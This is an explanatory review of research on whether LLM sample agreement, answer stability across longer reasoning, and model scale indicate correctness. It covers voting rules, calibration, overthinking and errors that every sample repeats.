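Zhang and colleagues also sampled five open models themselves, using one fixed prompt, and found that $\phi$ was about 1 on both benchmarks, as expected for independent draws from a single distribution. The values for GPT-4.1 were probably lower because students used different prompts. A simulation that let the answer frequencies vary between sets produced more than enough agreement to close the gap on AIME. But Zhang and colleagues caution that they cannot separate the effect of the models from that of the collection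 method.

If this is right, 50 samples precisely measure only how likely the model is to give an answer under a particular prompt, and another prompt can change that likelihood. For GPT-4.1 mini, the most common answer differed between two sets of samples on the same GPQA question in 40% of cases, and in 17% even when at least 98% of samples agreed. These rates may be somewhat high, because the sets could also have differed in unrecorded ways.

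The model's confidence in each individual answer doesn't help much either. Bahuguna found that when Qwen wrote its answer letter, it typically gave that letter odds of more than 700 million to one over the next-best one, even in samples that disagreed with the majority. By then, the model's earlier reasoning seems to have settled the answer. Across the whole benchmark, the margins were slightly larger for right samples than for wrong ones, but Bahuguna detected no difference between right and wrong samples on the same question.

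### Voting where nothing checks the answer

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested whether a cleverer way of combining each model's 25 samples could do better. They compared five rules:

- take the most common answer
- take the answer with the highest stated confidence
- weight each vote by its stated confidence
- weight each vote by how popular the model expects the answer to be
- take the "surprisingly popular" answer, which gets more votes than the models predicted.

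The last rule, which comes from research on human crowds, picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. For example, 80% of people might say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, while the average person expects 92% to say so. "No" then gets 20% of the votes instead of the predicted 8%, so the rule correctly picks "no" (the capital is Harrisburg). The method works when an informed minority can foresee the majority's mistake, but Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found no sign that language models reliably contain such a minority.

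None of the five rules consistently beat a single sample. On factual yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ benchmark, plain voting raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B from 74.0% to 79.9% but left Qwen3-235B at 69.9%. On commonsense questions, it raised Qwen3-235B from 75.6% to 77.1% and lowered GPT-OSS-20B from 62.5% to 38.9%. Such a large drop is odd because it requires that, on the questions the majority got wrong, at least 38% of samples were right on average, so the right answer must have narrowly lost many votes. The way the researchers collected or counted the answers may have contributed to the drop.

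The tests were also small, with 100 questions per benchmark except for Humanity's Last Exam, which had 35. With 100 questions, the margin of error on a vote's accuracy is roughly 9 percentage points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a gain of three or four points. The experiment is better evidence that voting is unreliable on such questions than that it is useless.

In the forecasting test, the models answered 100 yes-or-no questions about events that happened after their training data ended. Every rule for counting their answers did about as well as chance, but single samples were also right only 49–53% of the time. If the models had no useful information about these events, counting their answers differently could not have helped.

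In one test, models picked a letter after each of 10,000 random strings, and agreement between some pairs of models reached 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The measure allows for a general preference for certain letters, so the models must have reacted to the strings themselves in similar ways, perhaps to something as trivial as a letter that appeared in them. The test can't show how much of the agreement on real questions has such causes.

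Denisov-Blanch and colleagues say voting has worked in mathematics because verifiers, such as programs that check a solution, can filter out wrong answers, "not because agreement signals truth". This cannot explain the gains from plain voting, which uses no verifier. Wang and colleagues raised PaLM's accuracy on grade-school math problems by 18 percentage points just by counting matching answers. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) puts the typical gain from voting at 5–20% on those problems and on two benchmarks outside mathematics. Voting in mathematics may need a program that recognizes 1/2 and 0.5 as the same answer, like the symbolic matching in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), but such a program doesn't check whether the answer is right.

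In data from Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, voting seems to have worked on MATH, a set of competition problems, mainly because the models were usually right. The most common answer was wrong on only 4–26% of problems, depending on the model. On AIME, it was wrong on up to 76% of problems, but mistakes were more scattered. When the most common answer was wrong, it made up 20–63% of wrong responses, compared with 65–87% on MATH.

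If only 3 of 200 samples contain the right answer, a verifier can find it, but a vote will almost certainly discard it. Extra samples therefore help much more when a verifier can check them.

### Teaching a model confidence from its own agreement

Agreement is a weak signal of correctness, but other label-free signals are often weaker. On 50 GPQA questions, Ding found a rank correlation with correctness of 0.31 for agreement and 0.21 for GPT-4.1 mini's stated confidence, though the sample was too small to establish a difference. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) provides stronger evidence from nine open reasoning models tested on five sets of mathematics and general questions. Agreement among 100 samples had an average AUROC of 0.836, compared with 0.655 for token probabilities and 0.635 for stated confidence.

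Drawing a hundred samples per question takes a lot of compute, so Zollo and colleagues developed a method that needs only two, and only during a preparation stage. Let $S$ be the probability that a second sample gives the same answer as the first. One extra sample either matches or doesn't, so it gives a poor estimate of $S$ for that question. But across many questions, the share of matches estimates the average $S$. Suppose a model's first answers to 1,000 unlabeled questions each have an average token probability of about 90%, and the second sample matches on 700 of them. The method then reports 70% confidence whenever the model later gives an answer with that average token probability, without drawing a second sample.

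This reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 19.7 percentage points to 6.9. The same kind of calibration with an answer key brought it to about 5 points. But there is a limit to what unlabeled questions can achieve. If $C$ is the reported confidence and $Z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

$$\big|E[Z \mid C] - C\big| \;\le\; \big|E[S \mid C] - C\big| + \big|E[Z - S \mid C]\big|$$

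The left side is the error in the model's confidence. The first term on the right is the error in predicting agreement, which shrinks as the number of unlabeled questions grows. The second is the difference between agreement and correctness, which adding unlabeled questions doesn't reduce. Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that their method will repeat the mistakes of a model that is consistently wrong. Even with 100 samples per question, the gap between agreement and accuracy was 3.7 percentage points on mathematics but 14.4 on general questions.

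Training with an answer key does not fully avoid the problem. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to predict how likely they were to answer a multiple-choice question correctly. Before training, the correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy was only 0.04. After training, it was 0.73 on new questions.

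However, the models had in large part learned to predict their own consistency, which Yax and colleagues measured by how concentrated a model's probability was on one option. After training on medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence on new medical topics correlated 0.94 with its consistency and 0.81 with its accuracy. The model never predicted an accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing, even on questions where it almost always chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic problems similar to those in its training, its confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). When models trained on arithmetic were given science or medical questions, their confidence followed consistency again.

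This result suggests that consistency is informative, because the training rewarded only correct predictions of accuracy, and consistency was the cue that carried over to unfamiliar subjects. But it also means that a trained confidence score may not provide an independent check on an error that the model repeats across samples, especially on questions unlike those with known answers. Yax and colleagues tested only small models that answered without reasoning first, so larger models or reasoning models may behave differently.

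### Where agreement is most useful

How well agreement predicts correctness depends strongly on the answer format. For GPT-4.1 mini without prompted reasoning, the rank correlation between agreement and correctness was 0.26–0.35 on GPQA's four options and 0.52–0.59 on AIME's whole numbers, even though the model was right less often on AIME. There are many more possible wrong answers when the answer is a number, so wrong samples are less likely to agree. On GPQA, step-by-step reasoning also reduced the error rate among strongly agreed answers to 28%. None of these studies tested proofs, research plans or other long outputs.

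The difficulty of the questions matters at least as much. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) reports how often eight candidate answers to a medical question were unanimous and wrong:

| Medical benchmark | Questions with a unanimous answer | Unanimous answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, medicine | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA (expert level) | 29% | 79.0% |

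A unanimous answer is decent evidence of correctness on the first three benchmarks, but on the last, which has expert-level questions, four in five unanimous answers were wrong. Measuring reliability on MedQA would not have predicted this, because only about one in seven unanimous answers there was wrong. Unanimity was rarer on the hardest questions, but not rare enough to give much protection against these errors.

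The safest use of agreement is to decide how much computation to do. In Ding's data, a rule that stopped sampling once a consensus had formed used 60% fewer samples than a fixed 50, with no loss of accuracy. The rule only has to predict which answer will be most common, so it works even when that answer is wrong. Using low agreement to pass questions to a larger model is riskier, because the larger model has to be better at them. When Ding simulated this with the GPT-4.1 models, accuracy reached at most 36%, compared with 40% for giving every question to the mini model.

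## What does it show when an answer survives longer thinking?

Drawing more samples shows how often a model gives an answer, but not whether it would change that answer if it reasoned for longer. To test this, researchers cut off a saved chain of reasoning at several points. Some then add words such as "Final Answer:" to make the model answer immediately. Others let the model continue reasoning from each cut with new random draws and see which answer it reaches. The same answer can look unstable on one of these tests and stable on the other.

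### Forcing an answer partway through

*Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (Mo, Zhao and Geng, 2026) describes a math problem on which a small DeepSeek reasoning model gave the same wrong answer, 37, at ten checks in a row. When allowed to finish, it reached the correct answer, 46. Stopping it after three matching answers would have produced 37.

This was common. They ran the model three times on each of 500 problems from MATH, forced an answer every 64 tokens, and noted when three answers in a row first matched without a hedge such as "wait". That happened in 1,477 of the 1,500 runs. The matching answer was right only 50.5% of the time, while the final answers in the same runs were right 90.7% of the time. In 736 runs, the forced answers matched at some point on an answer that the model later dropped, and 84.2% of those runs still ended with the right answer.

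Much of this early agreement seems to be on placeholders. A model gives an answer when forced to, whether or not it has worked anything out, so Mo and colleagues asked for the answer in two different wordings at the same cut. If the model had already settled on a mistake, both wordings should have produced the same mistake. The two wordings produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of a chain, compared with 16% in the final third. Two people also read 134 cases in which the checks had agreed on a wrong answer. They judged that the model had settled on that answer in only 24.6% of them and had not yet settled on anything in 56.7%. The rest came from the format of the question. These cases came from a single model stopped after brief agreement, so the share of placeholders is probably higher than it would be under a stricter rule.

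Matching answers within a chain are also weaker evidence than matching answers from separate samples. Ten matching checks are closer to one independent answer than to ten, because at each check the model reads everything it read at the previous one, plus a little more, including any early mistake.

Requiring more matching answers in a row before stopping makes the model less likely to have changed its answer with further thinking, but the improvement is slow. When the model was stopped at its first answer, it would later have dropped that answer in 60% of cases. Requiring 12 matching answers reduced this to 10.6%, and requiring 24 reduced it to 7.0%. Requiring 30 brought no further improvement and saved only 8% of the tokens.

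These dropped answers help show which answer to believe when a short and a long chain disagree, as in the reservoir example. When 12 matching answers were required, the model later dropped 216 of the answers. It went from wrong to right in 155 cases, from one wrong answer to another in 45, and from right to wrong in 16. So on competition mathematics, the later answer is much more likely to be right, at least for models that get most problems right in the end.

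### Answers that never change

Other researchers have found that answers change much less often. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made models give an answer after every sentence of reasoning. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, changed its answer on only 32% of queries, and it wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. The type of task explains part of the difference. The 32% average includes tasks in which the model picks a software tool, where it almost never changed its choice, and multiple-choice questions, where about half of the reasoning chains kept the same answer throughout.

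At the other extreme, *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that a model could give the right answer after one step of reasoning on fewer than 4% of the questions it eventually got right. Accuracy rose gradually as the chain of reasoning grew. When a question takes several steps to work out, the right answer can't be stable from the start.

An answer that never changes can therefore have two explanations. The question may have been easy enough to answer at once, or the model may have written 760 tokens supporting an answer that its reasoning never really tested. In the second case, surviving longer thinking is weak evidence that the answer is correct. Mo and colleagues do report that when all the checks in a finished chain agreed, the answer was right 97.8% of the time, compared with 90.7% for final answers in general. But agreement over just the last five checks did no better than the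 general rate, presumably because nearly every chain settles on an answer before it ends.

The probability that the model assigns to its answer can be a better guide than agreement to when it has finished reasoning. Mo and colleagues tried 3,520 rules for stopping on agreement, and none met any of their three combined targets for accuracy and token savings, which were set in advance. DEER met all three. It tests a trial answer at natural breaks in the reasoning and stops when the model gives that answer a high enough probability. Its most cautious version used 28% fewer tokens and lost a third of a percentage point of accuracy.

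Probability is therefore useful for saving computation, but a high probability late in a chain can still accompany a wrong answer. *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Nogueira, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tracked the lowest probability that a model gave to any token of its answer, on 30 problems from AIME 2025. The average of this lowest probability kept rising toward 1 after the number of right answers had leveled off. The three models tested still got between about a quarter and a half of the problems wrong, so some of the added confidence must have been in wrong answers.

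### Do right answers hold better than wrong ones?

If stability is evidence of truth, models should return to right answers more often than to wrong ones. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues at Apple tested this in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026). They cut off a chain of thought partway, had the model continue from that point many times, and counted how often it reached the original chain's answer. To their surprise, models did not always return to right answers more often than to wrong ones, and some chains settled on a wrong answer very early. They show this only in example curves for two small models, which proves that such cases exist but not that they are common.

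Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Landscape of Thoughts*, found a similar pattern on 50 multiple-choice math problems. After each step, they measured the probability Llama-3.1-70B assigned to each option. Reasoning chains that ended in a wrong answer tended to settle early, in one case after 20–40% of the reasoning, while chains that ended in the right answer usually settled in the last fifth. This may be because a tempting mistake takes less work than the correct calculation. In the reservoir question, "the same" is available immediately, but "4% lower" requires a multiplication.

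The largest of these tests suggests the opposite. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) cut each chain of thought three quarters of the way through, had the model write the rest again, and checked whether the same answer came back, which they call prefix consistency. Right answers came back more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of five reasoning models and four science and mathematics benchmarks.

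The table gives four of them. The last two columns give the change in the odds that the original answer is right, calculated from the rates as if the averages applied to every question.

| Model and benchmark | Right answer returns | Wrong answer returns | Odds if it returns | Odds if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 95.5% | 61.7% | × 1.5 | ÷ 8.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, FrontierScience | 66.0% | 22.3% | × 3.0 | ÷ 2.3 |
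| Ministral3-14B, AIME 2025 | 77.3% | 26.1% | × 3.0 | ÷ 3.3 |
| Nemotron2-9B, FrontierScience | 45.0% | 37.5% | × 1.2 | ÷ 1.1 |

When GPT-OSS-120B thinks longer about AIME problems, it nearly always gives its right answers again, but it also repeats most of its wrong ones. A repeated answer is therefore only mild evidence of correctness, while an answer that isn't repeated is probably wrong. For Nemotron2-9B on FrontierScience, a set of olympiad-style science problems, whether an answer is repeated is almost no evidence of whether it is correct.

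Iwase and colleagues also use the test to weight votes, and proved when this beats an ordinary vote on a question with two possible answers. Suppose that a model is right in a share $\pi$ of its samples, and that right and wrong answers return with probabilities $r_C$ and $r_W$. If the original and the regenerated answer match, that answer gets a full vote. If they differ, each option gets the same partial vote, and these cancel out. With enough samples, the right answer wins if $\pi r_C$ is greater than $(1-\pi) r_W$, which rearranges to

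$$\pi > \frac{r_W}{r_C + r_W}$$

With GPT-OSS-120B's rates on FrontierScience, the right answer would need to appear in more than 25% of samples to win the weighted vote, compared with more than 50% for an ordinary vote. This is only an illustration, because it assumes two possible answers and real benchmarks have more. In practice, the weighted vote matched the best accuracy of ordinary voting with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens. Prefix consistency was better than the other signals tested at telling right from wrong samples on the same question in 15 of the 20 combinations, and its AUROCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.80 across all 20.

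The return rates come only from questions on which the model gave at least one right and one wrong answer. On a question that the model gets wrong every time, the wrong answer would presumably keep coming back. Prefix consistency helps to choose between answers when samples disagree, but it can't be expected to detect an error that all of them share.

The three findings are compatible because they concern different things. *Landscape of Thoughts* measures which answer is ahead at each point, and a wrong answer can lead early but not return when the model redoes the last quarter of its reasoning. Iwase and colleagues report averages, some of which could easily include individual wrong answers as stable as the ones in Bachmann and colleagues' curves. On average, then, an answer's return after fresh reasoning is evidence that it's correct, but the model's settling on it early is not.

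In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) compared interrupting a model with letting it finish. At 90 points where a small model had the right answer, they inserted a sentence into its reasoning that claimed to have found an error and gave a wrong answer. When they forced an answer immediately afterward, it was right only 32.2% of the time. When they let the model continue, its final answer was right 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the inserted sentence. Interrupting the model made its answer look fragile, even though its reasoning would nearly always have recovered.

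### The same model with reasoning switched on and off

Longer reasoning might also change what a model's errors look like. This is hard to study by comparing different models, because a reasoning model usually differs from an ordinary one in its training data and much else. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) avoids this problem by using Qwen3, an open model that can answer with or without a chain of reasoning using the same parameters. Althoubi took eight samples on each of 1,171 questions from five benchmarks, with reasoning on and off, at two sizes (8 and 32 billion parameters). Including four other models, the study had 74,944 samples, half of them from Qwen3.

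Althoubi measured how often a model's wrong answers to a question coincide. If $n$ samples are wrong, and $n_a$ of them give the particular wrong answer $a$, the collision index is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

This is the probability that two different wrong samples, picked at random, match. Suppose a model answers the reservoir question eight times with reasoning off and eight times with reasoning on, and gets it right three times in each set. With reasoning off, its five wrong answers are "the same" twice and three other answers once each. The index is (2 × 1)/(5 × 4) = 0.1, and the right answer wins a vote by 3 to 2. With reasoning on, the five wrong answers are "the same" four times and something else once. The index is (4 × 3)/(5 × 4) = 0.6, and the wrong answer wins by 4 to 3.

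In the real data, wrong answers coincided more often with reasoning on in all ten comparisons:

| Benchmark | 8B, off | 8B, on | 32B, off | 32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

If reasoning made no difference, all ten comparisons would go this way about once in a thousand tries. The comparisons aren't fully independent, since they involve only two sizes of one model, and several of the individual differences could be due to chance, but the overall pattern is very regular.

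The index was still higher with reasoning on when Althoubi compared the two settings only on questions where both made at least two errors. This held in nine of the ten comparisons, and the tenth had too few such questions to use. The typical increase hardly changed, from 0.133 to 0.124. This check, the most convincing part of the study, addresses the objection that the two settings fail on different questions. For example, the 8B model made at least two errors on 117 MATH-500 questions with reasoning off but only 25 with reasoning on, and the 25 are presumably harder.

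Other supporting evidence is weaker. With reasoning on, the models gave 43–65% as many distinct answers to the open-ended math questions as with it off, but a more accurate model would give fewer distinct answers anyway. On multiple-choice questions, the models used every option in both settings, and the index still rose. Althoubi argues that a habit of favoring one option, such as D, can't explain this, because the parameters are the same in both settings. This rules out a fixed habit, but the habit could still be stronger in one setting than in the other.

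The collision index for two samples corresponds to $c$ in the earlier formula for two models, where agreement raised confidence only if the confirming model was right more than $c/(1+c)$ of the time. For the 8B model on GPQA, reasoning raises the average index from 0.65 to 0.77, which raises that minimum from about 39% to 44%. At a given level of accuracy, a match between samples is therefore weaker evidence with reasoning than without it. But reasoning also makes the samples right more often, which makes a match stronger evidence.

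Althoubi measured that second effect by counting questions on which fewer than half of the eight samples were right. On these questions, the result of a vote can depend on whether the wrong answers differ from one another or agree. Reasoning shrank this group in all ten comparisons, from an average of 36.9% of questions to 13.6%, a factor of 2.7. The group includes questions with no right samples, which no vote could get right, so the reduction largely reflects the model becoming more accurate with reasoning.

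The two effects roughly cancel out. On MATH-500, voting among eight samples achieved a quarter of the improvement still available for both the reasoning models and the others. Accuracy rose by 1.1 percentage points for the reasoning models and 3.5 for the others because the reasoning models had much less room to improve. On the questions that a model mostly got wrong, voting found the right answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. This difference would fit with reasoning models having more concentrated errors, but it could be due to chance.

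Giving more confident samples more weight didn't reliably improve on a plain vote either. Althoubi tried seven ways of doing so on eight models and five benchmarks. Only five of the 280 combinations passed the usual test for statistical significance before correcting for the number of tests, while about 14 would be expected to pass by chance. The weighted and plain votes agreed 98.5% of the time, so weighting could rarely affect accuracy.

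When a model reasons first, high confidence in its final answer may even be a sign that the answer is wrong. In a formula that combined six signals, a higher probability on the final answer counted in favor of Qwen3-8B's answer with reasoning off and against it with reasoning on. The direction may depend partly on the other five signals, but the result fits Bahuguna's evidence that the model settles on its answer while reasoning, before writing it down.

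Agreement among samples was still a fairly good signal that an answer was correct with reasoning on. On the benchmarks other than MATH-500, its AUROC was 0.81 for the 8B model and 0.83 for the 32B model, compared with 0.87 and 0.89 with reasoning off.

### Tasks on which longer reasoning does harm

Mo and colleagues found that more reasoning mostly corrects answers, but researchers can design questions on which it makes them worse. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for such questions in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. Inverse scaling is performance that falls as model size or inference compute rises. In their simplest task, the prompt begins with something like "You have an apple and an orange", adds one to five distractors, and ends by asking how many fruits there are. The distractors are either pieces of Python code or irrelevant statements with numbers in them, and the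 answer is always 2. In two harder tasks, models predict grades from data with misleading features and solve logic puzzles with many interlocking clues.

The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the controlled setup, they used the prompt to tell the model how hard to think, from "don't think" to "ultrathink", together with a token budget or a built-in effort level. In the natural setup, they didn't mention length in the prompt. They took five samples per question, ranked them from shortest to longest, and compared accuracy at each rank across all questions.

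The results differed a good deal between models:

- **Claude Opus 4** fell from nearly 100% to about 85–90% on the counting task with numerical distractors as its reasoning grew, in both setups.
- **DeepSeek R1** fell from 70% to 30% with five numerical distractors in the natural setup, but not in the controlled one.
- **OpenAI's o3** was fairly stable with numerical distractors. With code distractors, it improved as its controlled reasoning grew.

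On the grades task, longer reasoning made some models shift from sensible predictors to misleading ones, though including a few worked examples in the prompt largely fixed this. On the logic puzzles, most of the nine models did worse when they reasoned longer without being prompted to, but several did better when the prompt asked for more thought.

The largest drop, R1's, is also the hardest to interpret. In the natural setup nobody assigns the length, so confused reasoning may have caused a long chain rather than resulted from it. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it*, found the same pattern on ordinary benchmarks. They drew 20 chains per question and compared the shortest with the longest. On three math competitions, the shortest chains from the full-size R1 were right 83.3% of the time and the longest 58.9%. For a 49-billion-parameter model from Nvidia, the gap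 was 34.5 percentage points. Harder questions still needed longer chains, but a chain that is long for its own question is often less reliable, even if the extra length is not the cause.

R1's drop may therefore show mainly that its reasoning runs longer when it gets distracted. Claude Opus 4's drop is better evidence that longer reasoning can itself lower accuracy, because it also appeared when the researchers set the reasoning budget.

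Gema and colleagues also tested tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, which collected tasks on which larger models do worse. Longer reasoning did little harm on these tasks and almost none on standard arithmetic problems. So the questions on which larger models do worse are mostly not the ones on which longer reasoning does harm. For someone without an answer key, this means that a larger model and longer reasoning aren't interchangeable checks, and an answer that passes one may still fail the other.

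All nine models date from 2025, and nobody appears to have published a direct rerun of these tasks on 2026 models, so these particular failures may have disappeared. The results still show that more thinking can make an answer worse when the right answer is obvious and the rest of the prompt is a distraction.

### Why accuracy seems to fall as chains get longer

Many graphs of accuracy against reasoning length rise and then decline, but the decline may come from harder questions rather than from models overthinking. Zhou, Rong and Lin point out that such graphs often include only the chains still running at each length. Chains on easier questions tend to finish first, so a growing share of the remaining chains are on hard ones.

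Suppose 100 chains have reached 2,000 tokens, and a forced answer would be right in 75 of them. Fifty now finish, all with right answers. Of the 50 that continue, 25 have the right answer. By 4,000 tokens, five more have found it, making 30 of 50. Accuracy among running chains has fallen from 75% to 60%, even though five chains went from wrong to right and none went from right to wrong.

To separate the two effects, let $A_S(T)$ be the accuracy at length $T$ of the chains that are still running at length $S$. The graph shows $A_T(T)$, and its change between $T$ and a greater length $T'$ is

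$$A_{T'}(T') - A_T(T) = \big[A_{T'}(T') - A_{T'}(T)\big] + \big[A_{T'}(T) - A_T(T)\big]$$

The first bracket compares the same chains over time, so it measures how reasoning changes their answers. The second compares the chains still running with the whole group, so it measures only the effect of which chains have stopped. In the example, the brackets are +10 and −25 percentage points, which add up to the 15-point fall.

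Zhou, Rong and Lin applied this to six small reasoning models on problems from MATH, between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The changes are in percentage points:

| Model | Accuracy among running chains | Change in the same chains' answers | Effect of chains finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
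| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | −7.5 | +9.1 | −16.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −2.6 | +7.6 | −10.2 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |

In every model, the chains that kept running improved. Where the graph declined, it did so because chains with right answers had stopped. The graph didn't decline for Qwen3.5-2B, the only 2026 model in the table. The improvement is less certain at greater lengths. Between 4,096 and 16,384 tokens, the smallest model's continuing chains gained about 8 points, but the margin of error runs from a loss of 4 to a gain of 22.

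A graph avoids the selection effect if it follows the same questions at every thinking length. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) did this with 60 AIME problems. They made a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model reason for up to 16,000 tokens, adding "Wait" whenever it tried to finish early. Accuracy rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9%. They interpret this as overthinking, and report that beyond about 7,000 tokens, more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

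However, their counts of changed answers don't match their accuracy figures. They list 79 changes from right to wrong and 24 from wrong to right between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens. With one run on each of 60 problems, those changes would have lowered accuracy by about 90 percentage points, but it fell by less than one. The accuracy figures suggest that very long reasoning stops helping on these problems and perhaps does slight harm.

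### Right answers lost along the way

Even if the chains improve on average, some reach a right answer and then lose it. To measure how often, Zhou, Rong and Lin took every chain from their smallest model that had a right answer at some check within the first 2,048 tokens, whether or not the chain kept that answer. They had the model continue four times from each of the resulting 379 starting points. Accuracy fell by an average of 3.6 percentage points, and at 348 of the points all four continuations kept the right answer.

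Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, found much higher rates. They studied five models that reason about images as well as text, and made them answer after every line of reasoning. When a chain of reasoning continued past the right answer, they called this verbose overthinking if the chain kept that answer and harmful overthinking if it ended with a wrong one. Harmful overthinking occurred on 11% of multiple-choice questions and 24% of free-form ones. Stopping every chain at its first right answer would have raised accuracy by nearly 10 percentage points on average. In the experiments by Zhou, Rong and Lin, stopping each chain at the best possible moment would have raised accuracy by only 1.8 points for the smallest model and 2.5 for a larger one.

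The studies differ in their models and tasks, and also in how often they check for an answer. If a model is forced to answer after every line, a placeholder answer will sometimes be right by luck, and if the final answer is wrong, the chain is counted as having lost a correct answer it had never worked out. Zhou, Rong and Lin found weak evidence of this in 240 of their own chains, where checking twice as often raised the number of lost answers from five to seven. Caldarella and colleagues reply that lucky guesses should be more common on multiple-choice questions, where they found less harmful overthinking. This is reasonable, but free-form questions may also be harder and take longer chains, which leaves more chances for both lucky guesses and real mistakes. Their 24% is probably best treated as an upper estimate.

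Both groups found it hard to gain accuracy by stopping early when nobody knows the right answer. In Caldarella and colleagues' tests, common methods of shortening chains removed up to half of the verbose overthinking but didn't reduce the harmful kind. When Zhou, Rong and Lin stopped chains as soon as their answers agreed, the smallest model's accuracy fell from 77.3% to 65.5%.

Rerunning the rest of the chain several times may be more useful. The losses that Zhou, Rong and Lin measured were concentrated in a few problems. At the 12 starting points where the original chain later lost its right answer, new continuations kept that answer only 47.9% of the time, compared with 98.0% at all other points. Someone who ran several continuations from those 12 points would see them split about evenly, and would know the answer was in doubt even without knowing which one was right.

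## Do errors fade or harden as models grow?

Rerunning a model can expose an error only if some runs give a different answer. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that models repeat on every run and counted how many remain as models get larger.

### Errors that every sample repeats

For each question, Tan and colleagues took the model's greedy answer and drew 15 more samples at a temperature of 0.5. They treated two answers as the same if an automatic test found that each implied the other, even if the wording differed. They called a wrong greedy answer a self-consistent error if all 15 samples matched it, and an inconsistent error otherwise.

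One study tested nine models on short science and trivia questions: five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, and four Llama models, from 1 to 70 billion. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

The exact counts depend on the temperature, and models might repeat some of these errors less consistently at a temperature of 1. Larger models also tend to put more probability on one answer, so the same temperature may be a weaker test for them than for small ones.

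The share of errors that are stable can rise even while their number falls, as with the invented older and newer models. If the number rises too, a stable answer can still become safer to accept. Suppose that two models answer the same 1,000 questions:

| Invented results | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Stable and right | 300 | 700 |
| Stable and wrong | 50 | 60 |
| Changing and right | 200 | 140 |
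| Changing and wrong | 450 | 100 |

The larger model makes 60 stable errors, up from 50 for the smaller model. Their share of all errors rises from 10% to 38%, mostly because the larger model makes fewer other errors. But 8% of the larger model's stable answers are wrong, compared with 14% of the smaller model's.

A steady or rising count is harder to explain, because a larger model presumably corrects some of the smaller one's stable errors. New stable errors must then replace those, perhaps on questions where the smaller model's wrong answers varied and the larger model has settled on one. This explanation fits Ding's finding that GPT-4.1's samples agreed more than the mini model's without being right more often. But Tan and colleagues report only totals, so we can't tell whether large and small models make stable errors on the same questions. Comparing sizes won't expose errors the models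 share, but the smaller model will often disagree with the larger one's new errors.

### Why the usual detectors miss them

A common way to measure disagreement between free-text answers is semantic entropy. It groups samples by meaning and calculates how evenly they are spread over the groups. If a share $p_k$ of the samples falls in group $k$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Ten samples with the same meaning have an entropy of 0, an even split between two meanings gives 0.69, and ten different meanings give 2.30. High entropy suggests the answer may be wrong.

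On four models, semantic entropy separated inconsistent errors from right answers well, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92. For self-consistent errors, the AUROCs were 0.36 to 0.54, which is about chance or worse. This follows almost directly from the definition, because Tan and colleagues selected these errors for having samples that agree, which puts their entropy near zero. Some right answers vary more between samples, so they look more doubtful than these errors.

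The results for detectors that don't compare samples are more informative. On self-consistent errors, average token probability had AUROCs of only 0.46 to 0.63, and asking the model whether its own answer was true gave 0.53 to 0.75. Tan and colleagues got somewhat better results with a probe, a small classifier trained on labeled examples to recognize errors from a model's hidden states (the numbers the model computes while processing text). Its AUROCs were 0.69 to 0.79 when they trained it on one set of questions and tested it on the other.

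They improved on this with a cross-model probe, which gives the question and the answer to a second model and reads that model's hidden states too. If $s_M$ is the error score from the model that answered and $s_V$ is the score from the second model, the combined score is

$$s = (1-\lambda)\,s_M + \lambda\,s_V$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight that works best on a separate set of labeled questions. This raised the AUROCs to between 0.79 and 0.88. The method needs an answer key for training, so it isn't a label-free signal, but what it learns on trivia carries over to science questions and the other way around.

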